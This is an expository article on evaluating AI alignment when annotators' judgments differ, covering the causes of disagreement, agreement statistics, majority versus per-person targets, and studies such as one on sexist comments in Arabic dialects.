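# Evaluating alignment when the correct answer differs from person to person

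## Why people give different answers to the same item

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people want it to. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, check it largely by comparing a model's output with human judgments. These judgments come from annotators, people who judge texts or model responses for a dataset. An annotator might decide whether a post is hateful, rate a reply out of five, or choose the better of two responses. Several annotators often judge the same item. The makers of the dataset then usually keep only the majority label, the answer that most annotators gave, and treat it as correct.

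Treating the majority label as correct is fine for asking whether a photo contains a bird. It is much less reliable for asking whether a reply is too long, a joke is offensive or a piece of advice is good. A model can match the majority label on such questions and still give a particular user a response they dislike. Personalized alignment tries to fit a model's behavior to the individual user's preferences or values. Anyone testing it must first ask why people's answers differed, because only some of the differences are worth fitting.

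### How judgments become scores

Much of the data for training chatbots consists of preference pairs: two responses to the same request, of which a person says which is better. From many pairs developers train a reward model, which scores responses by how much it predicts people will prefer them, and then tune the language model to earn high scores. The common Bradley–Terry form gives each response a single number $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

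$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula does not depend on who is choosing. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the best fit is $r_A = r_B$, which is also the best fit when nobody can tell the two responses apart.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's. Reward models favored one response about as strongly on these pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. LLM judges, which are language models that rate or compare responses in place of people, also kept picking a winner when annotators disagreed.

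### Five causes of disagreement

The plainest cause is a slip: someone misreads, misclicks or stops paying attention. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, explain each label, and come back at least a month later to judge all the explanations, including their own. In one item the first sentence put the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second put it as high as five dollars. One annotator answered that the second followed from the first, then rejected that answer on the return visit. Overall the annotators failed to reaffirm about 11 percent of their explained labels. (They had seen each other's explanations by then, so persuasion may account for part of it.)

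Careful people can also disagree because the item is ambiguous. For example, a user in HelpSteer2 wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response described itself as robust and scalable, while the other showed a command prompt and waited for input. Each response follows from a reasonable reading of the request. Zhang and colleagues found such competing readings in 20 percent of the disagreements they examined from MultiPref and 22 percent of those from HelpSteer2.

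Unclear guidelines produce similar-looking splits. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of labeling names in a text that begins "Berlin decided". Unless the guidelines cover cities that stand for governments, one annotator will mark Berlin as a location and another as an organization. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much guidelines matter by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. Annotators who were asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed 73.9 percent of the time on average. Agreement reached 93.7 percent in the group given detailed rules for what counts as hate speech. These annotators didn't need to change their minds about what is hateful to reach that level, because they were answering a different question. In the third group,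 which received a short definition without the rules, agreement was 72.5 percent.

People can also notice the same fault but rate it differently because they use the rating scale differently. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers how much relevant information an answer about a news article had left out. Several workers pointed to the same omission, a passage about sherpas who might not return, but disagreed on whether it was "minor" or "major". Asking people which of two responses they prefer removes much of this problem, since a strict grader who takes a point off everything still ranks the same response first.

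People also give different answers because they want different things from a response. When a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, some annotators prefer a 356-word response on factors to consider, while others prefer a 53-word response that leaves it to personal preference. Length contributed to 38 percent of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined in MultiPref and 44 percent of those in HelpSteer2, more than any other cause. Annotators' values can also lead them to disagree, for example when one response refuses to discuss physically disciplining a pet and the other lists ways to do it.

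Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and few from annotator error. That is plausible, but their method can't quite establish it. Three of them assigned the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the original annotators, and they agreed only moderately with each other. On the necklace question, the recorded choice would look the same whether the annotator liked short answers or clicked at random.

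### Which differences a personalized system should follow

Personalized alignment should follow differences in values and taste. It helps no one if a system imitates a user's misclicks or their strictness with a five-point scale. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Personalization may be appropriate when annotators' values differ, but if they differ because they understood the question differently, the question needs fixing.

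*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) also matches remedies to causes. It suggests retraining annotators who ignore instructions, rewriting instructions that leave gaps, and filtering out items that lack necessary information. It also suggests better instructions for subjectivity, which makes sense when a dataset needs one answer per item. But if the dataset is meant to record what individuals want, those instructions would remove the differences it is supposed to capture.

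Ambiguous items are the awkward case. If a user who writes "pretend you are a server" always wants the command prompt, a personalized system ought to learn that. If the same user means different things on different days, it ought to ask. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer notation that keeps these possibilities apart. They write the answer of person $i$ to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

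$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the interpretation people share, and $\delta_{ij}$ is this person's lasting departure from it. $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty or ambiguity for everyone, $\rho_i$ is the person's consistent habits as an annotator, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is temporary noise such as fatigue. A personalized system should aim for $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, which is what the person actually believes or wants.

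However, $\rho_i$ is also stable, so a difference that recurs may still be a repeated mistake. Chew and colleagues imagine two annotators who both consider sarcasm offensive, one of whom regularly fails to notice it. Shown "Whatever you say, boss" twice, that annotator answers "not offensive" both times, which is wrong by their own standard.

Sometimes people have no preference between the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues point to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. An annotator who has to choose between two routine greetings may also have no preference, but the dataset records the vote like any other.

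### From error to perspectivism to personalization

Early methods could not represent most of these distinctions. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces the older approach to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which assumes that every item has one hidden true label and estimates that label together with each annotator's error rates. Such a model treats an annotator who repeatedly disagrees with the others as unreliable. Later versions accounted for item difficulty and differences in expertise, but they still estimated a single true label for each item.

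By 2015 researchers were challenging the assumption itself. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued that the spread of a crowd's answers is informative because it shows the range of reasonable interpretations. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) developed this idea into a program now known as perspectivism, the view that researchers should keep and model differing judgments instead of merging them into one label. In its weak version, researchers gather many opinions but may still reduce them to one label at the end; in its strong version, they keep all the opinions through training and testing. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences, as opposed to errors such as attention slips. The LeWiDi shared tasks, a series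 of public competitions, have since given researchers common datasets for predicting disagreement.

Most of that work concerned classifiers. Chatbots raised the further question of what a system should do when people are known to disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three options: present the whole range of reasonable answers, adopt a specified perspective on request, or give answers in the proportions found in a target population. Researchers still disagree about how personalization relates to these options. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as adopting a perspective, in this case a single user's. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat it as a neighboring field, because a model can succeed with individuals and fail with a population, or the reverse. Separating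 the two is safer for testing, since a model could reproduce a population's fifty-fifty split exactly while giving every user the answer they didn't want.

Preference datasets have lagged behind the theory. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) observes that major public datasets still use one annotator per item or merge several annotators' answers into a consensus label.

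### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers commonly summarize disagreement with a single number. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of comparisons between two annotators in which both gave the same answer. Percent agreement can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the others. For example, two annotators who each say "harmless" nine times in ten at random will agree 82 percent of the time on average.

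Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two annotators:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each answer. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

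$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

with $D_o$ the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. It handles any number of annotators, tolerates missing answers, and can count a near miss on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a distant one.

Correcting for chance can lower measured agreement sharply. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators giving their personal views had 73.9 percent agreement but a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 67 percent agreement. The group with detailed rules had a kappa of 0.78.

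No version of kappa identifies why people disagree. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref, and Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. Both are close to the 0.20 for personal views on hatefulness, though the comparison is rough because these are different variants of kappa. Nobody could tell from the three numbers alone which one came from reading tissue samples and which from comparing chatbot replies.

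High agreement can be misleading too, since annotators can all misread a question in the same way. Harvey and colleagues also describe annotation managers who attributed widespread low agreement to carelessness, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them, when unclear instructions or unanswerable items were more likely causes.

### Five people, four items

In an invented example, five people, A to E, compare two responses for each of four items and say which they prefer.

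| Item | A | B | C | D | E | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | first | first | first | first | 5–0 |
| 2 | first | first | first | first | second | 4–1 |
| 3 | first | first | second | first | second | 3–2 |
| 4 | first | first | first | second | second | 3–2 |

Each item allows ten comparisons between two people, so there are 40 in all, and 24 of them match, which is 60 percent agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is about −0.01, because 15 of the 20 votes went to the first response and randomly shuffled votes would match about as often. Cohen's kappa for D and E is 0.2, because they agree on two of the four items and would be expected to agree on 1.5 by chance. Kappa is undefined for A and B because both always chose the first response, so chance agreement is 100 percent and the formula divides zero by zero.

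E dissents three times and is the obvious candidate for removal. Removing E raises percent agreement to 75 percent, which makes the data look cleaner, but alpha falls to −0.07 because the remaining votes are even more lopsided.

We can't tell from E's answers whether E was careless or has different values. Someone flipping a coin would choose the second response on at least three of four items about 31 percent of the time, so carelessness could easily explain these answers. A strong preference for short replies could also explain them, if the second response was the shorter one on items 2, 3 and 4. Or E may have taken "better" to mean "kinder". The only cause we can rule out is differing use of a rating scale, since nobody used one.

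The majority label is "first" on every item, and E disagrees with it on three of them. If E has a settled taste, the majority label is wrong for E on those three, and a personalized system should follow E's votes over those of the other four people. If E answered at random, a system that did so would be learning noise. These twenty votes fit both explanations equally well, and more people voting on the same four items wouldn't help. Telling the two apart requires more evidence about E, such as E's answers to the same items on another day, or E's reasons.

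## Choosing the target: one shared answer, a distribution, or an answer for each person

Whether E has a settled taste matters only if someone wants a system to follow it, and not every system should. Suppose three people read a comment under a video and two of them call it sexist. A platform deciding whether to delete the comment needs one answer, because the decision applies to everyone. A team choosing which comments deserve a second look needs to know that readers split two to one. A filter that hides comments one user would find sexist needs that user's answer, which other people's answers can only help predict.

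The votes are the same in each case. What changes is the target, the answer against which a tester scores the system.

| Target | Question it answers | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| One shared answer | What should the system do or say for everyone? | A question of fact, or a single policy for all users |
| A label distribution | How do people divide on this item? | Reporting the spread of opinion, or flagging contested items |
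| An answer for each person | What would this person say? | Adapting to the user |

A label distribution, also called a soft label, is the share of annotators who gave each answer to an item.

The shared answer can differ from the majority label. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) that majority voting can discard the views of the annotators who know most, and that disagreement deserves attention in objective tasks as well as in matters of opinion. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues give the example of an annotator whose ratings are far from the group's average. This annotator looks biased in the statistical sense, but may belong to the community a post is about and understand it better than the other annotators do. When a question has a correct answer, testers should take it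 from the best evidence or the people best placed to know, and use the majority vote only when they have nothing better.

Individual answers are the most informative target because researchers can calculate the distribution and the majority from them, but can't recover individual answers from either. In the five-person example, items 3 and 4 both split 3–2, but C and E dissent on item 3, while D and E dissent on item 4. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) argues from three collections of emotion labels that two very different sets of annotations can produce the same distribution. Researchers who keep each person's answers, rather than only the shares or the majorities, can choose the target later.

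### The arithmetic of the majority label

In the five-person example, the majority answer is "first" on every item, so a predictor that always answers "first" scores 100 percent against the majority labels. However, it matches only 15 of the 20 individual judgments: four each for A and B, three each for C and D, and one for E. The individual error rate, the share of person-item combinations for which the predicted answer is wrong, is 25 percent, and three of the five errors are on E's judgments.

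No predictor that gives everyone the same answer can beat 15, because the majority answer is by definition the one that matches most people on each item. A personalized method has to beat this consensus baseline, which is hard because the baseline already gets three in four judgments right without using any information about the individual.

Knowing the exact distribution doesn't help match individuals' answers either. A system that picked answers at random in the right proportions would match all five people on item 1, an average of 3.4 on item 2, and an average of 2.6 on each of the others. That averages 13.6 matches out of 20, fewer than the majority answer gets.

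A system that has learned E's taste perfectly scores four out of four against E's own votes but one out of four against the majority labels. A tester who used the majority labels would conclude that personalization had made the system much worse.

Even so, Fleisig and colleagues note that most perspectivist papers scored their models against aggregated labels. They explain that a model usually gives a single output, which researchers had few ways to judge except by its similarity to the aggregated label. Jiang, Ustun and Hullman (2024), in *Learning from Personal Preferences*, instead propose personalized error metrics, which require a model to do well across a varied population.

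### Sexist comments in three Arabic dialects

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tried all three targets. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labeled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. The annotators split two to one on 34.1 percent of the comments. They also seemed to have different thresholds for calling a comment sexist, since one Moroccan annotator marked about a third of the comments and another marked more than half.

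Some of the splits are surely slips, since annotators who saw 96 of the comments a second time repeated their earlier label only 93.4 percent of the time on average. But slips can't explain most of the splits. If the three annotators were interchangeable and differed only because of slips, two of them would disagree as often as one annotator disagrees with their own earlier label, about 6.6 percent of the time. A two-to-one split contains two mismatched pairs out of three, so splits would occur one and a half times as often, on about 10 percent of comments. The sample of 96 is small, but the observed split rate of 34 percent is far higher than that.

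Bazaid and Zubiaga fine-tuned two Arabic encoders, small language models suited to classifying text, on part of the data. They also prompted OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.6 Terra and four language models built for Arabic, giving them the annotators' definition of sexism and a few labeled examples. Each model had separate versions to predict the majority label, the share of "sexist" votes, or each annotator's own label.

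GPT-5.6 Terra and the better encoder scored similarly against majority labels on 1,347 held-out comments. Their macro-F1, which averages how well a classifier handles each of the two classes, was 0.799 and 0.771 out of 1. Across the test sets, however, false alarms made up 71 to 86 percent of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, compared with 42 to 58 percent of the encoders'. Many of GPT-5.6 Terra's false alarms were on religious advice about modesty. One such comment, which all three annotators had labeled not sexist, told a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. The encoders missed sexism that came without insults, such as a comment assigning wives the duties of obedience and raising children.

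The single summary score hid this pattern, not the majority label. Bazaid and Zubiaga counted the false alarms against the same majority labels, and any tester who separates errors by type would find the pattern. The majority label does hide which annotators a model disagrees with. The errors the researchers read closely included 19 derogatory generalizations about women with a majority label of "not sexist". One annotator had dissented on 14 of them, so a model that called one of those comments sexist agreed with an annotator but was still marked wrong.

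Different models also suit different people. On the Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83 to 85 percent with the two annotators who called the most comments sexist, and 73 percent with the third. The encoders' agreement with the same three people varied by at most three points. Choosing between these models partly means choosing whose judgment to follow, and the macro-F1 scores don't show this difference.

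A yes-or-no prediction can't match a divided vote in any case. Bazaid and Zubiaga measure the distance between the true share of "sexist" votes, $s$, and the predicted share, $\hat{s}$, as

$$MD = 2\,|s - \hat{s}|$$

The distance includes a factor of 2 because the share of "not sexist" votes is off by the same amount as the share of "sexist" votes. If two of three annotators say "sexist", then $s = 2/3$. A firm "sexist" answer means $\hat{s} = 1$, which is 1/3 too high, so the distance is 2/3. A firm "not sexist" answer is 4/3 away. If only one annotator says "sexist", the two distances are reversed. A yes-or-no answer to an item with a 2–1 split is therefore at least 2/3 from the distribution, even when it agrees with the majority.

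This limit explains less of the models' error than one might expect. About 31 percent of the test comments were split, so a yes-or-no predictor that got every majority label right would have an average distance of about 0.21 from the actual distribution. The best system in the study did worse, at 0.398, even though it was free to predict vote shares.

Training the encoders on vote shares or individual votes left macro-F1 about the same. Vote shares mostly made the encoders' predictions less extreme, so they matched the annotators better on split comments and worse on unanimous ones. No version reliably identified which comments people would split on.

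Targeting individual annotators' answers also had mixed results. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave GPT-5.6 Terra eight of an annotator's labels and asked it to judge as that annotator would. Its individual error rate fell on the Saudi and Egyptian comments but rose from 20.6 to 23.7 percent on the Moroccan ones. Knowing the individual should have helped most on the Moroccan comments, because those annotators differed most in how readily they called a comment sexist, but eight examples may be too few.

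### The case for following the individual

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a model fitted to average preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60 percent of annotators like direct answers and 40 percent like careful caveats, training favors directness and the 40 percent get a worse model. The problem grows with the number of traits. Suppose people also split 60–40 on length and on formality, and the three preferences are independent. Only about 22 percent hold the majority preference on all three, so a model that follows the majority goes against most people's preferences on at least one trait.

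Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, a change that helps some people and harms nobody, because users with majority tastes keep what they had. That is true only if the system infers each user's preferences correctly. In the five-person example, a method that gets E entirely right gains three matches over the consensus baseline. If it also misjudges A and B twice each, it loses four matches and ends up at 14, one fewer than the baseline. Personalization also requires data about every user, including those who were already content.

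The paper answers several objections. One is that nobody can audit a system or hold it to account if it behaves differently for each user. Gârbacea replies that a system can vary its style and emphasis while accuracy and safety stay fixed, which seems right. Another objection is that a detailed profile of a user can be used to manipulate them. Gârbacea replies that imposing the majority's norms on everyone is also a form of manipulation. This reply is weak, because imposing a bland default is a different harm from targeting someone's known weaknesses, and only the second requires a profile. Sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, is a more everyday version of the same risk.

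The objection that matters most for testing is that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea answers that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable while others depend on context, so models need to be more sophisticated. That answer works for preferences that shift with something a system can detect, such as urgency, but not for answers that change at random.

Xu and colleagues argue for preserving variation on different grounds. They consider it an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) that researchers should protect because it embodies the plurality of human values, whether or not doing so improves any score. Their argument therefore holds despite results like those from the Arabic comments, where learning from disagreement left macro-F1 unchanged. But it supports keeping individual answers on record, not necessarily acting on them. They give the example of a court,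 which must issue one binding ruling but can publish the dissenting opinions alongside it. They also concede that such variation remains difficult to distinguish from errors.

Discarding disagreement may also make training less effective. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses, then trained models to be less toxic using different ways of handling disagreement in the ratings. Keeping every rating lowered measured toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for majority votes. Using only the items on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039, but this also discarded most of the data. Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, at 0.229, even though an average erases who gave which rating, just as a majority vote does. The experiment is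 therefore a good reason to use all the ratings, but no particular reason to aim for a different answer for each person.

### The case for one policy

Some systems have to treat everyone alike. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask what a single policy, or rule for choosing responses, should aim for when its users want different things. They divide people into types, each with its own reward for every response, and prove that only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives the problem a definite solution. The plain average is the natural choice, since any other weighting counts some people more than others.

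Under the Bradley–Terry formula, only the difference between two rewards affects which response a person picks. If we add 10 to all of one type's rewards, that type's choices stay the same, so we can't detect the change from choices alone. Ranking responses by average reward still gives the same result, because every response's average rises by the same amount. A rule such as "do the best for the worst-off type" may give a different result, because the added 10 can change which type is worst off.

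Standard training doesn't optimize for the average, though. In effect, it ranks responses by how often a randomly chosen annotator would prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally common types of reader and summaries of three lengths. The numbers are rewards.

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
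|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The average favors short or long summaries, but the Bradley–Terry formula implies that medium summaries win 50.3 percent of votes against either, so they rank first although nobody strongly wants them. The margin is tiny, but more data wouldn't reverse it. Votes are a poor measure of strong preferences because, for example, Type A prefers long to medium by three points and already votes that way 95 percent of the time, so an even stronger preference could add few votes.

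Correcting this takes information about the annotators. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous votes are not enough to recover the ranking by average reward. Knowing which pairs of votes came from the same person allows a partial correction, because it shows how much people differ. For a full correction, they suggest learning a separate reward model for each type of annotator and averaging the results. So even a developer who wants a single policy has reason to find out what different people want.

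In the summaries example, the best single policy earns an average reward of 1.33. Giving type A long summaries, type B short ones and type C medium ones earns 4, 4 and 1, an average of 3. The theorem gives developers a target if they must treat everyone alike, but it doesn't establish whether they must. Shirali and colleagues say a single policy makes sense when the system can't tell which type of user it faces, or when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preference. Neither situation applies to a summarizer, since it can ask how long the summary should be.

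Averaging also assumes that a reward gap of 4 means the same for everyone. In this model, the size of the gap depends on how consistently a person chooses. Someone who picks the long summary over the short one 98 percent of the time gets a gap of 4, and someone who picks it 73 percent of the time gets a gap of 1. But people also choose inconsistently when tired or in a hurry, and the average then gives them less weight no matter how much they care. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that how to combine people's rewards is a social and policy question, and warn against using the trained policy to represent what a population wants.

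### Sorting items by who should decide

Even a system that adapts to its users should give everyone the same answer to some questions. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, sort tasks by how subjective they are. The least subjective tasks involve manifest content, such as how often a name appears in a document. Next comes latent pattern content, such as what an ambiguous image shows. Guidelines can define this content, but reasonable people still sometimes differ about it. The most subjective tasks involve latent projective content, where people must draw on their own beliefs and experiences, for instance to decide whether a phrase is sexist. Kraus and Kroll would resolve disagreement about word counts and preserve it in the more subjective tasks.

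They also warn against using rules to force annotators to agree. They recount that researchers at UCLA were so intent on getting annotators to agree about violence on television that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Agreement was high, but few viewers would have grouped the two shows together.

But subjectivity alone can't determine the target. Whether a comment is sexist is as subjective for the platform that deletes it as for the user who filters it. The choice also depends on who bears the consequences, and Gârbacea uses this to decide what can be personalized. Style, tone, length, format and technical level mainly affect the user, so the user can choose them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms third parties must stay the same for everyone. On value-laden or sensitive topics, Gârbacea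 would allow personalization with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them.

Putting the two schemes together gives a procedure that testers can follow before they collect any judgments:

1. Break the item into separate questions. "Is this a good answer about painkillers?" mixes the dose, the warnings, the length and the tone.
2. Ask whether evidence could show one of the answers to be wrong. If it could, as with the dose, there is a correct answer for all. Take it from evidence or experts, and score the system against it for every user.
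3. Ask whether the answer could seriously harm the user or affect anyone else. If so, a shared limit binds everyone. Someone accountable has to set the limit, and testers check that the system respects it whoever is asking. A label distribution is useful here to show how contested the limit is.
4. Leave the rest to the user, including any choice among answers that the limit allows. Score the system against that user's own answers.

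The question annotators answer should then match the decision the system will make. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, while others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the dress code than to say that it matched the description. Answers to the descriptive question would therefore be a poor target for a system that enforces the dress code.

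Pilot data can show where the sorting went wrong. If everyone gives the same answer to an item whose answer was expected to depend on the user, the majority label works for all of them. If people split on an item that was expected to have a correct answer, the item may be ambiguous, or some of them may know more than others.

Chew and colleagues offer a more formal check for datasets in which annotators also judge each other's labels. They use a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation comes from the items, from individual annotators, and from particular pairs of annotators who tend to accept or reject each other's labels. A single truth is defensible if the items account for most of the variation, while individual answers fit better if the annotators and pairs do. They applied the model to the four VariErr annotators' judgments of sentence pairs. Annotators differed in strictness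 about as much as items differed in difficulty (standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.97), and the standard deviation for pairs of annotators was 0.48. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to having individual truths than a single one.

Four people are a small sample for that conclusion. The paper also notes that two annotators may agree consistently because they share a shortcut, or because both are experts and the others aren't. A check like this can show that a difference is stable, but it can't change which target an item should have, since two people who consistently misjudge a safe dose are both still wrong.

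### Groups as a middle course

Learning each person's preferences takes more data than most systems have, so some researchers model groups instead. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) notes that training a model for every annotator takes a lot of computation, and that the data are very uneven when many annotators take part. It proposes clustering annotators who gave the same labels to the same items and using the majority label within each cluster. Jiang and colleagues likewise train a set of models, each for a different segment of the population.

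In the five-person example, A and B could form one group and C, D and E another. The majority answer in A and B's group is "first" on all four items. In the other group it is "first" on items 1 and 2 and "second" on items 3 and 4. Predicting each group's majority answer matches 17 of the 20 judgments, up from 15, and E's matches rise from one to three. But nobody in E's group agrees with its majority on every item. E differs on item 2, D on item 3 and C on item 4. The gain is also inflated, because the same votes were used to form the groups and to score the predictions.

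Clustering by agreement also has a practical drawback, because new users have to answer some questions before the system can place them in a cluster. Gender, age or politics may be available from the start, and they make some difference to how people rate responses. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated responses 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

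People within these groups still disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women and the same among men, and it ranged only from 0.33 to 0.44 across the groups the researchers compared. An alpha of 0.38 means that two women rating the same response disagree 62 percent as much as they would by chance. Knowing that a user is a woman therefore does little to predict how she would rate a particular response.

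More specific facts about people can predict disagreement better than demographics. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation each did little on their own to predict who would disagree. Knowing how people used social media and whether they saw toxic content online as a problem helped greatly. Fazelpour and Fleisher distinguish belonging to a marginalized group from holding a standpoint associated with it. A member of the group may not share the standpoint, so recruiting by demographics alone doesn't guarantee that a dataset includes it.

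Using a group's typical answer as the target for each member fails the members who answer differently. This repeats the mistake of using a majority label for everyone, only on a smaller scale, and if the group is demographic, the system is also stereotyping those members. A group average is safer as a first guess about a new user, which the system drops as it collects that user's own answers.

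## Collecting judgments that can reveal individual differences

To score a system against each user's own answers, testers need data that let them separate the person's effect on an answer from other effects, such as those of the item, the wording of the question and chance. Few existing datasets allow this, and the missing data are hard to collect later. For example, testers can't ask anonymous website visitors to judge the same two responses again.

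### Shared items or people's own requests

In two well-known public datasets, people judge responses to requests they wrote themselves. In Chatbot Arena, a visitor to a website types a request, sees responses from two unnamed language models and picks the better response. PRISM focuses on values and controversial opinions. Its participants, recruited from around the world, each held five or six conversations with various models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a test of personalized reward models from both datasets.

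Users' own requests are realistic, and users know what they meant by them. An annotator shown "Pretend you are a postgresql server" has to guess whether the user wanted a command prompt.

The drawback is that people's judgments hardly overlap. The Chatbot Arena part of the test has 131 users, who judged 1,338 pairs of responses to 1,170 different requests. The PRISM part has 723 users and 16,705 pairs for 10,935 requests. PRISM has more pairs per request because it shows several responses at once, so one person who scores four responses to a request produces six pairs without any overlap with other people. Even if two people typed the same request, they would probably see different responses.

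Suppose Ana asks a chatbot for capital cities and unit conversions and picks the shorter response nine times out of ten, while Ben asks for cover letters and picks the longer response just as often. Ana may like brevity more than Ben does, or they may have identical tastes and both want short facts and long letters. In the notation of Chew and colleagues, each answer depends on $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, the shared view of the item plus this person's departure from it. When only one person judges each item, the data depend only on the sum, so any way of dividing it between the two terms fits equally well.

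If Ana always made the same kinds of request, a system could serve her without separating her own preferences from those most people have for such requests. A tester has to separate them, because a model that had learned only that people prefer short factual answers and long letters would predict both people's choices without any information about either person. The tester also can't calculate the consensus baseline, since an item with one vote has no majority. An ordinary reward model can replace that baseline, but the personalized model may then score higher just because it is a better model overall.

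Researchers can partly make up for missing overlap by assuming that people weigh the same few qualities everywhere. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write person $i$'s reward for response $y$ to request $x$ as

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x, y)$$

Each $\phi^j$ scores the response on one quality, and $\lambda_i^j$ is the weight this person gives that quality. The method learns the qualities from data in which several people judged each request. A new user then answers 10 to 20 questions, which the method chooses one at a time to reduce uncertainty about that user's weights. In a test with real users, the personalized responses beat GPT-4o's default responses 67 percent of the time.

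So even a method that asks each person different questions needs to start with shared items. Questions chosen for each person are better for fitting a model than for testing one, because they concentrate on areas where the model was unsure and differ from user to user. A fixed set that everyone answers makes a fairer test.

A pooled design keeps some realism because each participant contributes a request they really have. The testers generate two responses to each request, and every participant judges the responses to every request. The person who contributed a request knows what they meant by it, and their judgment can be compared with everyone else's. Participants have to be willing to share their requests, which rules out the most private ones.

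### Splitting the budget

Judgments cost money, which testers can spend on more people, more items per person or repeats of the same items. Most research on how to divide the money compares adding annotators per item with adding items. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, summarize two sets of simulations they ran with colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to real datasets with many answers per item and used it to simulate answers from a crowd and two AI models. Model A answered with the same probabilities as the crowd, while model B's answers were slightly off. They then asked how many human judgments it takes to show that A is better.

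The best number of annotators per item depended mostly on how the models were scored. On a set of toxicity ratings, scoring against the most common answer took 2,500 judgments and worked best with one annotator per item, while scoring against the full distribution of answers took 1,000 judgments and worked best with 120. Across five datasets, matching the full distribution worked best with 40 to 240 annotators per item. Matching the most common answer worked best with one or two on four of the five.

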